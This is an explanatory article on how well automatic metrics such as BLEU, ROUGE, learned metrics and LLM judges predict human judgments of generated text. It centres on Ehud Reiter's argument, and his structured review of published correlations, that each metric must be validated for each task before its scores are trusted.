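# How well automatic metrics predict human judgment of generated text, and Ehud Reiter's case for validating them task by task

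## What automatic metrics compute, and the question Reiter asked

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, such as a marine forecast from a table of wind speeds, a summary of a doctor's consultation, a translation, or a reply to a prompt. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) point out in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that the term used to cover only text made from structured data. Most researchers now use it for almost any task in which a program produces text. People who build such programs need to know whether a change has improved the output. They can ask readers, which takes time and money, or run an automatic metric, a program that scores the quality of a text or a whole system without a person judging it.

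Published evaluations of generated text rely mainly on automatic metrics. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who received his doctorate in natural language generation in 1990, has spent about twenty years testing whether this reliance is justified. He argues that a metric's score is meaningful only if a study has shown that it predicts human evaluation or real usefulness for that kind of task.

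Scoring generated text is hard because most writing tasks have many good answers. Reiter's 2017 blog post *How to do an NLG Evaluation* describes a day when the temperature rises from 10°C at midnight to 20°C at noon and then drops back. One forecaster could write "maximum temperature of 20 at noon", and another "nice day with a noontime high of 20, but chilly in the evenings". Both may serve the reader well, yet the only words they share are "of" and "20". A program that treats the first forecast as the right answer and looks for its words in the second will give the second a very low score.

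### Word overlap

The best-known metric, BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), works in roughly that way. *BLEU*, a 2002 paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, introduced it to spare developers of machine translation the weeks or months that a human evaluation could take. Its premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU therefore needs human-written reference texts to compare with the generated text, preferably several for each input.

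The program compares texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it counts the n-grams in the generated text that also occur in a reference, and divides by the number of n-grams in the generated text. The result is the precision, written p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs and so on. A repeated word counts only up to the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. This rule lowers the one-word precision of "the the the the the the the" against "The cat is on the mat" from a perfect 7/7 to 2/7. For a test set of many sentences, the program adds up the matches across all sentences before dividing.

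BLEU then combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × exp[ ¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) ]

BP = 1 if c > ℓ, and BP = exp(1 − ℓ/c) if c ≤ ℓ

Here c is the total length of the generated text and ℓ is the total length of the references, using for each generated sentence the reference closest to it in length. The penalty is necessary because very short outputs tend to get high precision. For example, the output "of the" matches almost any English paragraph perfectly.

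BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, but they are comparable only when they come from the same test set and the same references. Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator's work at 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

A small invented example shows what the formula registers and what it misses. Suppose a system writes instructions for a nurse, and the reference text is:

*give 5 mg of morphine every four hours as needed*

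The system's output is:

*give 50 mg of morphine every four hours as needed*

Nine of the ten words match, so the one-word precision is 9/10, or 0.90. Of the output's nine two-word sequences, all but "give 50" and "50 mg" appear in the reference, so the two-word precision is 7/9, or 0.78. For three and four words, the fractions are 6/8 and 5/7. The product of the four fractions is 0.375, and there is no length penalty because the two texts are the same length. The BLEU score is the fourth root of that product, 0.78, even though the output specifies a tenfold overdose.

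Suppose another system writes "administer morphine 5 mg every 4 hours if required". The instruction is correct. Its one-word precision is 5/9 and its two-word precision is 1/8, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so BLEU, which uses the geometric mean of these precisions, is 0.

Papineni and colleagues addressed the second case by intending BLEU for averages over a whole test set, and they warned that scores on individual sentences often differ from human judgment. Over hundreds of sentences, some matches of every length will turn up, and if several translators with different styles write the references, harmless rewording should lower all systems' scores about equally. Averaging helps much less with the first case, because a system that got the dose wrong in a thousand sentences of this kind would still score about 0.78 overall.

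Other overlap metrics calculate overlap differently. ROUGE, the usual choice in summarisation, measures recall, which is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the generated text. For the overdose, the two-word figure is again 7/9. NIST is a version of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight. Edit distance, the simplest, counts the fewest changes needed to turn one text into the other. The correct dose and the overdose differ by one character.

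### Learned similarity and LLM judges

Instead of matching words, a second family of metrics does something closer to matching meanings. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a vector (a long list of numbers), then measures how close the vectors of the generated text are to those of the reference. It therefore doesn't treat "needed" and "required" as a plain mismatch. BLEURT is based on the language model BERT and trained to predict the ratings people give to texts, using many synthetic examples to supplement the real ratings. COMET does a similar job for translation, and some versions of it need no reference.

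These metrics handle rewording better, but they may still miss the overdose, since a model that places words of similar use close together may well place "5" close to "50". Gehrmann and colleagues cite several studies in which even current metrics failed on simple examples designed to fool them.

The third family is the LLM judge, a large language model that a researcher prompts to rate or compare generated texts. In his 2024 lecture *Automatic Evaluation*, Reiter gives the example of GEMBA-MQM, a prompt for judging translations. It tells the model to act as an annotator, provides the source sentence and its translation but no reference text, and asks for the errors, sorted into types such as mistranslation, omission and grammar. To have a model judge accuracy, the researcher has to supply the system's input, because a judge given only the sentence about morphine could at most flag the dose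 as unusual, without being able to check it.

LLM judges spread partly because the systems under test had improved. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, observes that language models now sometimes write better than the people who supply the references. When they do, distance from the reference is no longer a sensible measure of quality, because a better text may differ from the reference where it improves on it. Nearly all generated text is also fluent now, so evaluators care more about false statements, omissions and whether a text suits its context. An LLM judge given the prescription could catch the overdose, but evaluators have to measure how often it does so and on what sort of text, because they can't tell from reading the prompt.

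### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers call an evaluation intrinsic if it judges the text itself, using a metric or people's ratings on a scale, and extrinsic if it measures what the text does for the people who use it. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), describe an early extrinsic evaluation from 1999, in which a researcher had people carry out instructions generated by four different algorithms and counted the mistakes they made.

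To test a metric, a researcher needs a gold standard, the trusted evaluation that the metric is meant to predict. It usually comes from people and may be of either sort. A validation study measures how well the metric agrees with the gold standard on the same outputs. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) outlines the procedure, which is to evaluate several systems or texts with both the metric and the gold standard, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of results.

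The original BLEU paper contained such a study. Papineni and colleagues treated three commercial translation programs and two human translators as five "systems" translating Chinese news. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rated 250 of the translated sentences from 1 to 5. The English speakers judged only fluency and readability, while the Chinese speakers could also judge whether the translation preserved the meaning. Across the five systems, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and at 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

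Those are system-level correlations. Each system contributes one average metric score and one average rating, so each coefficient is calculated from five pairs of numbers. A text-level correlation uses the scores of single texts and is usually lower, because the metric's errors on particular sentences are not averaged out.

Three coefficients are in common use. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the metric's score for system i, yᵢ its human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the two means, then

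r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

A system raises r if its metric score and human rating are both above average or both below, and lowers r if one is above and the other below. The value ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the points lie exactly on a rising line. With BLEU's 0.99, the human ratings could be predicted almost exactly from the five metric scores. Near 0, a higher score doesn't help predict a higher rating. Reiter and Belz found a value of −0.09 between NIST scores and experts' ratings of accuracy for one set of weather-forecast generators, so a developer using NIST scores to pick the most accurate generator would have done about as well choosing at random.

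Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the metric orders the systems. Kendall's coefficient, in its simplest form, takes the number of pairs of systems that the metric orders correctly, subtracts the number it orders wrongly, and divides by the total number of pairs.

The choice of correlation coefficient can affect whether a metric looks good enough to trust. In an imaginary example, four systems have metric scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and average human ratings of 2.0, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.0. The metric puts only one pair in the wrong order, the two best systems. Pearson's r is 0.87, Spearman's coefficient is 0.80 and Kendall's is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the 2024 lecture, Reiter said that he wanted a correlation of at least 0.85 before trusting a metric, and that most are a lot lower. The imaginary metric meets that threshold on Pearson's r but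 not on the other two coefficients.

### Reiter's question

Papineni and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that BLEU could be adapted to summarisation or similar NLG tasks, though their evidence came from translation. NLG researchers began using the metric anyway, because it was fast and translation researchers seemed to be making progress with it.

In his 2018 review, Reiter asks whether BLEU scores correlate with the real-world utility of a system and the satisfaction of its users. The same question applies to any metric, and he explains it by a comparison with medicine. A trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, because waiting to see how long they live takes years. Viral load is then a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Doctors accept it because other studies have tied it to survival and there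 is a plausible biological reason for the link. A BLEU score is also a surrogate. Reiter and Belz wrote that the reason for believing in it seems to be an intuition that texts which look alike will work alike, and the example of the two doses shows how that intuition can fail. Reiter therefore considers using BLEU "only sensible in the presence of validation studies".

Reiter had been running such studies for some time. He and Anja Belz of the University of Brighton compared several forecast generators, one built from hand-written rules and others statistical, using ratings from experts and non-experts and scores from a set of metrics. *Comparing automatic and human evaluation of NLG systems* (2006) reported that NIST correlated best with the human ratings, at above 0.8, but that every metric examined was biased towards generators that choose their wording by frequency. A metric could therefore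 correlate well with human ratings overall and still mislead a researcher about one type of system. Their longer 2009 study added a second experiment and concluded that the metrics might be of some use for judging language but should not be used for judging content.

The 2018 review widened the search to other people's results, covering 284 correlations from 34 papers, and reached a stricter conclusion. It found that BLEU was good enough for a developer's quick checks on a translation system, but that the evidence did not support using it outside translation.

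Since then Reiter has increasingly questioned the gold standard itself, because ratings from paid strangers in a laboratory are also a surrogate. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2025) called for more impact evaluation, which measures how a deployed system changes outcomes for real users. He estimated that about 0.1% of the papers in his field's main archive include any impact evaluation.

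The original question now applies to LLM judges, a new kind of metric. In the 2024 lecture, Reiter's list of common mistakes included the attitude of an OpenAI researcher who was convinced that GPT-4, the company's own model, did a great job of evaluation and so used it. Reiter wanted evidence instead of "gut feeling". Two years later he wrote that LLM judges seem to work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers use them "without checking that they are effective in their use case".

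## What the published correlations for BLEU show

By 2017 researchers had been comparing BLEU with human judgment for fifteen years, and their results ranged from near-perfect agreement to negative correlations. To make sense of them, Reiter used a structured review, a method from clinical medicine. The reviewer sets search terms and rules for inclusion, rather than choosing papers they already know and think important, as in an ordinary literature review. They then record the same facts from every paper that qualifies, so that someone else can repeat the work.

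### The search and the rules

In late June 2017 Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles containing terms such as "bleu", "metric validity" and "pitfalls evaluation". He added every paper that reported results from the metrics contests at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Research teams enter metrics, and the organisers measure how well each one agrees with people's judgments of that year's translation systems. He did not search preprints because many were unreviewed drafts.

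He then read the candidates and kept only correlations between a standard version of BLEU and a human evaluation, measured with Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. He excluded NIST and a version of BLEU adapted for Arabic as non-standard. At least one of the systems also had to be a computer program, and the study had to include at least five systems, or five texts if it scored texts individually.

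A comparison needs at least five systems for a Spearman coefficient to be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 1 in 20. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a metric that ranks them at random has a 1 in 12 chance of either matching the human order exactly or reversing it. With five systems there are 120 possible orders, and the chance falls to 1 in 60. Researchers still publish smaller comparisons. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares BLEU with human ratings of three systems per language. For Fongbe, BLEU swaps the second and third systems, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.5. People had rated those two systems 1.05 and 1.03, so a shift of a few hundredths in the ratings would have raised the coefficient to 1.

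To avoid double counting, Reiter left out results that a later paper repeated or improved, including his own 2006 study with Belz. When authors reported several variants of BLEU and preferred none, he used the one that agreed best with human judgments, which tilts the review slightly in BLEU's favour. He also noted possible bias against BLEU, for example when authors were presenting a rival metric and had reason to want BLEU to do badly.

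Reiter ended up with 284 correlations from 34 papers. A few papers with many correlations could have dominated the result, so he repeated the analysis with each paper counting equally and got similar results.

### A threshold from medicine

Reiter sorted the correlations into four bands: high (0.85 or above), medium (0.70 to 0.85), low (0 to 0.70) and negative. He took the first three from a 2015 review of surrogate endpoints in cancer research by Vinay Prasad and colleagues. They had drawn on criteria from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses the benefits of medical treatments. The institute essentially accepts a surrogate only if reliable validation studies show a medium or high correlation with what happens to patients.

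A medical cut-off may not suit text evaluation, but it has the advantage that nobody chose it with BLEU in mind. It is also statistically reasonable. The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variation in human ratings explained by a straight-line prediction from the metric. That share is 72% at 0.85 and 49% at 0.70, so at the bottom of the medium band such a prediction leaves about half the variation between systems unexplained.

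Some mistakes do more harm than others, though. A health authority that trusts a poor surrogate may pay for a drug that doesn't prolong anyone's life, while a developer who briefly trusts BLEU may lose only an afternoon's work. A looser threshold could be sensible for the developer, and a stricter one for a hospital choosing software to write its discharge letters.

There is also a technical problem, because Reiter applied the same bands to three coefficients that run on different scales. If metric scores and human ratings follow a joint normal distribution, Kendall's τ and Pearson's r are related by

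τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

An r of 0.85 then corresponds to a τ of 0.65, so the same metric, tested on the same systems, would have a high correlation by one coefficient and a low correlation by the other. The choice of coefficient matters mainly near the boundaries between these categories. For example, a τ of 0.30 corresponds to an r of about 0.45, which is still low.

### Translation and other tasks

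For machine translation, BLEU's system-level correlations with human judgment were mostly medium or high, but its correlations for single translations were poor. For NLG, which here means text generation other than translation, correlations were poor at both levels. Of the six correlations Reiter found for other kinds of language system, five were low and one, from a 2015 paper by Yvette Graham on summarisation, was high.

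The published evidence gives a developer some reason to use BLEU when choosing between two translation systems, but little reason to use it to decide which of two translations of a sentence to show a customer, or which of two programs writes better weather forecasts. Part of the difference between translations and forecasts probably arises because a translator has to say what the source says, while the writer of a report also chooses what to include.

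All these correlations are with human evaluations done in artificial settings, mostly ratings and rankings. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and its correlations were all low or negative.

### Ten contests on the same language pair

The figures for translation systems look less reassuring when they come from one narrow task. Ten of the papers reported results from the WMT contests of 2007 to 2016, and each included translation of news between German and English. In every case the human evaluation consisted of ranking translations. Reiter put the system-level correlations side by side:

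| Contest | Coefficient | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | Spearman | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

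Only six of these twenty correlations reach the medium band, so BLEU did worse here than in the translation studies as a whole. In 2009, people tended to give lower rankings to the English-to-German systems with higher BLEU scores. The correlation was 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. BLEU usually did better when the output was English, but in 2008 it did much worse.

The columns should be read with some caution, because the contests switched from Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's in 2014. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, note that outliers can unduly influence Pearson's coefficient. If both BLEU and the judges place one system far below the rest, the coefficient can be high even though BLEU orders the other systems no better than chance. Outliers might partly explain the steady figures of 0.83 to 0.88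 for German to English. The switch can't explain the whole improvement, since the 2013 figure of 0.90 is a Spearman coefficient, and it can't explain the swings before 2014.

Reiter concluded that BLEU's agreement with people depends heavily on which systems are compared, which texts they translate and exactly how the judges work. Chance may also be at least part of the explanation, because a correlation over a small number of systems is unstable. Either way, BLEU would have been a poor guide in 2014 for a researcher who relied on it because of the 2013 English-to-German result. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome in new cases, and the 2013 validation did not hold a year later, even on nearly the same task.

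Similar differences still occur. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that BLEU correlated moderately with human judgment for translation from Esperanto into Spanish, but performed close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto.

### The verdict and its limits

Reiter accepted BLEU for what he called diagnostic evaluation, the quick checks that developers of translation systems use to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", as BLEU's inventors had intended. He rejected it for other tasks and for individual texts. He also argued that, even in translation, BLEU should not be the main evidence for a paper's claim that a new method works.

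He made that last restriction because the correlations varied widely, the validation studies did not measure real-world outcomes, and BLEU's bias towards some technologies was poorly understood. Earlier researchers had suggested that BLEU matches human judgments more closely when all the systems work in similar ways. Reiter could not test this because many papers did not say how their systems worked. The question worried him because neural networks were becoming prominent in translation, and nobody knew whether BLEU scored them fairly.

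Reiter said he would change his recommendations if good validation studies identified contexts in which BLEU reliably predicts real-world usefulness. Companies that offer online translation could supply some of that evidence. They probably run many A/B tests, which give different users different systems, and could publish how the results correlate with BLEU.

The review has several limits, most of which Reiter acknowledged. It covers only BLEU, so it can't settle whether ROUGE or a learned metric is valid. It also covers only one archive, which he called "far from ideal" because many relevant studies appeared elsewhere. The archive's search function looked only at titles, so it would miss any paper that reported a BLEU correlation in passing. Colleagues later told him about papers he had missed. He read them and found them consistent with his conclusions, but left them out because adding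 hand-picked papers would have defeated the purpose of a structured review.

The analysis also gives a correlation from five systems the same weight as one from fifty, whereas a statistician combining medical trials would normally give the larger study more weight. Equal weighting makes the exact spread of the results hard to interpret. It affects the conclusion about NLG less, because Reiter put the burden of proof on the people who use BLEU, so that conclusion rests only on a lack of good evidence for the metric.

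### BLEU in later WMT contests

After 2018 the case for replacing BLEU in translation grew stronger. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) reports that in the contests of the early 2020s, learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT agreed better with people than word overlap did. It also reports that MetricX, another learned metric, became the state of the art in 2022 and 2023, though no metric was best in every domain. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) quotes advice from 2021, "Do not use BLEU", from researchers who also believed that BLEU had encouraged developers to build systems that score well on it. The organisers of the 2022 contest put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report.

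The 2025 contest complicated this picture. Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 14 language pairs with human-written references, with about 20 translation systems for most pairs. Human annotators marked errors in the translations and, for nearly all the language pairs, also scored each translation from 0 to 100. The organisers measured agreement at system level with soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether the metric and the annotators agree on the better system in every pair of systems, allowing for how certain each result is. Guessing would give about 0.5. One control metric, which was given only the source text and so could not tell the systems apart, scored 0.509.

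BLEU scored 0.770, behind the best LLM judge, GPT-4.1 (0.849), but well ahead of COMET-22 (0.709) and MetricX-25 (0.711), which belong to the two families that were expected to replace it. On single texts, BLEU scored slightly higher than both learned metrics and clearly higher than GPT-4.1.

Reiter's bands apply to correlations, so these accuracies need a rough conversion first. BLEU scored 0.767 on a plain count of correctly ordered pairs. Doubling that and subtracting one gives a Kendall's τ of 0.53, which the formula above converts to a Pearson correlation of about 0.74. BLEU was still in the medium band, roughly where the 2018 review had placed it for translation systems.

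Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested several possible causes. The texts were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. A further analysis found that part of the explanation was that some developers train their translation systems to score well on a learned metric, which then tends to overrate their output. When the organisers removed the systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU barely moved, at 0.769. Developers' heavy use of COMET thus seems to have made it a less reliable measure, much as critics had earlier said of BLEU, and to have given BLEU its lead over COMET-22.

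Even without that advantage, the learned metrics agreed only modestly with human judgments. *In the Blind* (2026), which uses data from the same contest, reports average system-level Kendall coefficients of 0.29 for MetricX and 0.12 for xCOMET, a relative of COMET.

The 2025 results also show how large a difference in BLEU must be before human scores are likely to support it. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and report it in points. Lavie and colleagues found that a gap of 0.87 points between two systems gave an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. A gap of 3.0 points gave an 80% chance that BLEU's ranking matched a significant difference in the human scores. A researcher who reports a statistically significant gain of one point may therefore have shown only that BLEU changed. The organisers warned against using these thresholds in place of human evaluation.

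In the 2026 contest, LLM judges took the lead at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces results for eight language pairs from the organisers' report. They include spBLEU, which applies BLEU's formula to pieces of words, but not plain BLEU. The table below compares the two years, with GPT-4.1 as the LLM judge in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. chrF measures the overlap of character sequences.

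| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single texts, 2025 | Single texts, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLEU | 0.770 | – | 0.543 | – |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.551 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.554 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.539 | 0.610 |
| LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.489 | 0.736 |

In the columns for single texts, the 2025 figures are accuracies and the 2026 figures are Pearson correlations between differences in scores, an approach that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) had proposed. The languages and the human scoring method also changed, so the table can't show how much any metric improved. In 2026, spBLEU was close to the LLM judge at ranking systems but far behind it on single texts.

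The reference texts changed too. According to WMT (2026), any references in the latest contest were machine translations that people had edited or that a program or person had selected, instead of fresh human translations. An overlap metric may then favour systems whose wording resembles the output of the machine that produced the reference. Most LLM judges in the contest avoided this risk by working without a reference. Even so, in the scores that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a judge built on an older model, Llama 3.3, reached only 0.510 on single texts, below spBLEU.

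## Why a metric that works on one task may fail on another

BLEU's agreement with people rose and fell from one translation contest to the next, and it was poor outside translation. Reiter's explanation is that a validation study only establishes something about the conditions in which it was run. His argument, put together from the 2009 paper with Belz and the 2018 review, runs as follows:

1. A metric is a stand-in. Nobody wants a high BLEU score for its own sake. People want text that serves its readers, and the score matters only so far as it predicts that.
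2. The formula does not guarantee the prediction. Researchers have to observe whether high scores go with good texts, and they always observe it for particular systems, texts, readers and criteria of quality.
3. A change in any of these can weaken the link or reverse it.
4. A researcher who takes a metric to a new task therefore has to show the link again before relying on it.

BLEU's formula guarantees little about quality, because a scrambled sentence can score as well as the original. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examines a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Ten of its 17 neighbouring pairs also occurred in the reference translations. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that did not match gives eight pieces, which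 can be reordered without losing any matches. All 8! = 40,320 possible orders score at least as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some longer sentences in the same evaluation, the number of orders exceeded 10⁷³.

Nearly all of these rearrangements are nonsense. BLEU can agree with human judges only because real translation programs rarely produce them.

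### Viral load and the WISC test

Medicine and psychology have long had to deal with measures that work in one setting and fail in another. Many studies support the use of viral load, for example, but it could still mislead doctors about a drug that suppresses the virus but has fatal side effects. Reiter and Belz report that both fields consider it very risky to assume that a validation result holds in a new context without further evidence.

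The WISC, an intelligence test for children, is an example from psychology. It was a variant of an adult test, the WAIS, whose original version was developed using data only from people of European descent. Some American school systems used the WISC to decide which children should go into special education classes. In the 1970s, researchers found that its scores correlated with teachers' assessments for children of European descent, but not for children from other ethnic groups. The test was later revised to make it valid for a wider range of children.

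A validation study of only the first group would have found a respectable correlation, but schools could not have told from it that the result might not hold for the other children. The fault may have been in the teachers' assessments, which could also be biased. Either way, the schools had no evidence that a score meant the same thing for every child they tested.

### Choosing what to say

Translation systems generally don't choose which facts to include, so Reiter and Belz saw no reason to expect a translation metric to evaluate that choice in a forecast or a summary.

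Suppose a forecaster's reference text is "light winds in the morning, thunderstorms by mid-afternoon". One program writes "light winds in the morning, easing by mid-afternoon". Seven of its eight words match, but it omits the storm, which readers most need to know about. Another writes "thunderstorms after lunch, calm before", which includes the storm but matches only one word in five. As Callison-Burch and colleagues point out, BLEU gives all words equal weight, so it penalizes leaving out "thunderstorms" no more than leaving out "the".

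A source sentence determines what every translation of it should contain, so differences in overlap come mostly from wording and from mistakes, such as leaving out a storm. When programs choose their own content, a low score doesn't show whether the program used different wording, chose other facts that are just as useful, or missed something vital.

Gehrmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Kryscinski and colleagues, who had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 news articles on two aspects of content and two of language. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with either kind of quality. Deutsch and Roth found that many similarity metrics are much better at detecting whether two summaries share a topic than whether they share information, which may explain the result.

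Even the version of ROUGE that best matches human judgment changes from one dataset to another. Each version counts shared word sequences of a given length, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-3 counts three-word sequences. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) brings together several comparisons. On one set of news summaries, ROUGE-1 agreed least with people and ROUGE-4 agreed most. On summaries of scientific articles, the versions that count longer sequences did better, especially ROUGE-3. A third study, on different data, found that ROUGE-1 was best.

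### Outputs as good as the references

Metrics tend to look best when the systems under test differ a lot in quality. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that human ratings measure quality perfectly, and that a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of quality across the systems (how widely they are spread) and σ_e the standard deviation of the error. Pearson's correlation between the metric and the ratings is then

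r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If σ_q is 1 and σ_e is 0.5, the correlation r is 0.89, which Reiter would count as high. If weak systems disappear as the field matures and σ_q falls to 0.25, r drops to 0.45, even though the metric's errors are the same size.

Gehrmann and colleagues report that Peyrard found that summarisation metrics with a good record disagreed with one another when all the summaries were good. Bhandari and colleagues revisited the result and found the same disagreement among summaries that were about equally bad. The narrow range of quality seems to have caused the disagreement more than the high quality did.

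Novikova and colleagues found a related limit in 2017, when they compared metrics with human judgments of text generated from data. The correlations were poor for individual texts. According to Oliva and colleagues, the word-overlap metrics could identify bad output but had trouble distinguishing mediocre output from good output. Such a metric could help someone debug a broken system, but it would be much less useful to a developer whose system already writes acceptable text and who wants to know whether the latest change improved it.

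Reference-based metrics can also fail when outputs are better than the references, as Reiter warned in 2026. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred news summaries written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to those of other systems, while reference-based metrics scored the GPT-3 summaries lower. A larger test set would not have fixed this, because the error was systematic.

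### What writers do and what readers need

A metric that uses references measures how closely a program imitates human writers, while most human evaluations measure how a text affects readers. Reiter and Belz note that the two can give different results even when the writers are competent professionals, because writers don't always produce the best text for the reader. Some users of offshore weather forecasts thought a computer's forecasts were better than the human ones. Wording changes that pleased those users could easily have lowered the program's BLEU score.

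In 2008, Belz and Gatt tested whether automatic metrics predict how well people can use generated referring expressions, phrases such as "the red chair on the left" that pick out one object among several. They measured how long people took to find the right object and how many mistakes they made. None of the metrics, which included BLEU, ROUGE and some designed for this task, correlated significantly with either measure. Belz and Gatt concluded, in words that Gehrmann and colleagues quote, that a system's ability to produce human-like output "may be completely unrelated to its effect on human task-performance".

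The metrics tended to agree with each other. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found the same pattern, with correlations of at least 0.78 between metrics but mostly 0.49 to 0.59 between metrics and human judgments. Gains on five metrics may therefore provide little more evidence than a gain on one.

References can also be unsuitable for the task. In many datasets for turning tables into text, the human-written references contain information that isn't in the table. Someone writing a footballer's biography might add a fact from memory. Dhingra and colleagues showed that BLEU and ROUGE then give a program higher scores for making similar unsupported statements. The same metric may work better with different references. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference summaries in a news dataset with ones written by freelance writers, a version of ROUGE agreed better with human ratings of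 faithfulness, meaning whether a summary keeps to what the article says.

One alternative is to measure something the task requires. In *Automated metrics that agree with human judgements on generated output*, Foster considers this for an embodied conversational agent, an on-screen character that talks to users. Comparing the system's choices with those in a human-derived corpus had predicted people's judgments poorly. Foster reports that metrics based on properties of the task often give a better assessment, although someone has to design new ones for each domain.

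### Systems built in different ways

The WISC result has a close parallel in machine translation. In the 2005 translation evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute, the Arabic-to-English entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven of the entries. Six were statistical systems that built translations out of phrases learned from the same collection of texts, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Among these six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in human ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survived) and 74% for fluency. English speakers produced the seventh entry, which people liked best, by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result, without reading the Arabic. With that entry included, the figures fell to 14% for adequacy and 0.2% for fluency.

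A human-edited entry is an odd test of a metric meant for machine output, and one point out of seven can distort any correlation. So Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second comparison with Systran, a commercial translation program based on hand-written rules. They built a good statistical French-to-English system, then made weaker versions by cutting the training data. From these they chose one trained on 1/64 of the data, which had a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each of the three systems, and their ratings showed that Systran was much better than its BLEU score suggested.

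The statistical systems probably had an advantage because they learned their phrases from the same collection of parliamentary proceedings that supplied the test sentences and references. When they had a choice of wording, they would tend to pick the one used in the references. Systran's rules didn't steer it towards that wording. The experiment included only one rule-based program, so it can't show how large the bias usually is, but it shows that BLEU could get the comparison badly wrong.

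Bias of this kind can also lead people to dismiss good ideas. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested revisiting research on grammar and word meanings in translation, which people had judged unpromising because it failed to raise BLEU scores.

### Fluency and accuracy

A measure can be valid for one purpose and poor for a similar-sounding one. Reiter and Belz cite the SAT, the American university admissions test, which has a limited correlation with students' first-year results but predicts their performance over a four-year degree poorly.

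In 2005, Stent, Marge and Singhai compared human judgments of computer-generated paraphrases with scores from several metrics, including BLEU, NIST and ROUGE. The metrics correlated moderately with adequacy but hardly at all with fluency. Reiter and Belz later found roughly the opposite for weather forecasts, where metrics had some success in predicting human ratings of clarity but none in predicting ratings of accuracy.

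Reiter and Belz suspected that the references explained the difference. The paraphrase study had only one reference for each output, the sentence the program had been asked to paraphrase, so a program that changed almost nothing would get a high score. Judges would probably find its output accurate, since it was nearly a copy, but they would have no reason to find it more fluent. If they were right, the metrics mainly measured how little the program had paraphrased. Stent and colleagues recommended using several references, but warned that even three or four were unlikely to cover all the acceptable variation.

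A third study, *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* (Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2010), got different results from both. It tested programs that turn an abstract grammatical representation into a sentence. Two judges rated 2,114 versions of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* for adequacy and fluency. Several metrics correlated moderately with both ratings. BLEU's correlation with fluency was 0.62, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, did about as well. But when people had rated one system significantly higher than another, every metric got some of the comparisons wrong, and different metrics made different mistakes.

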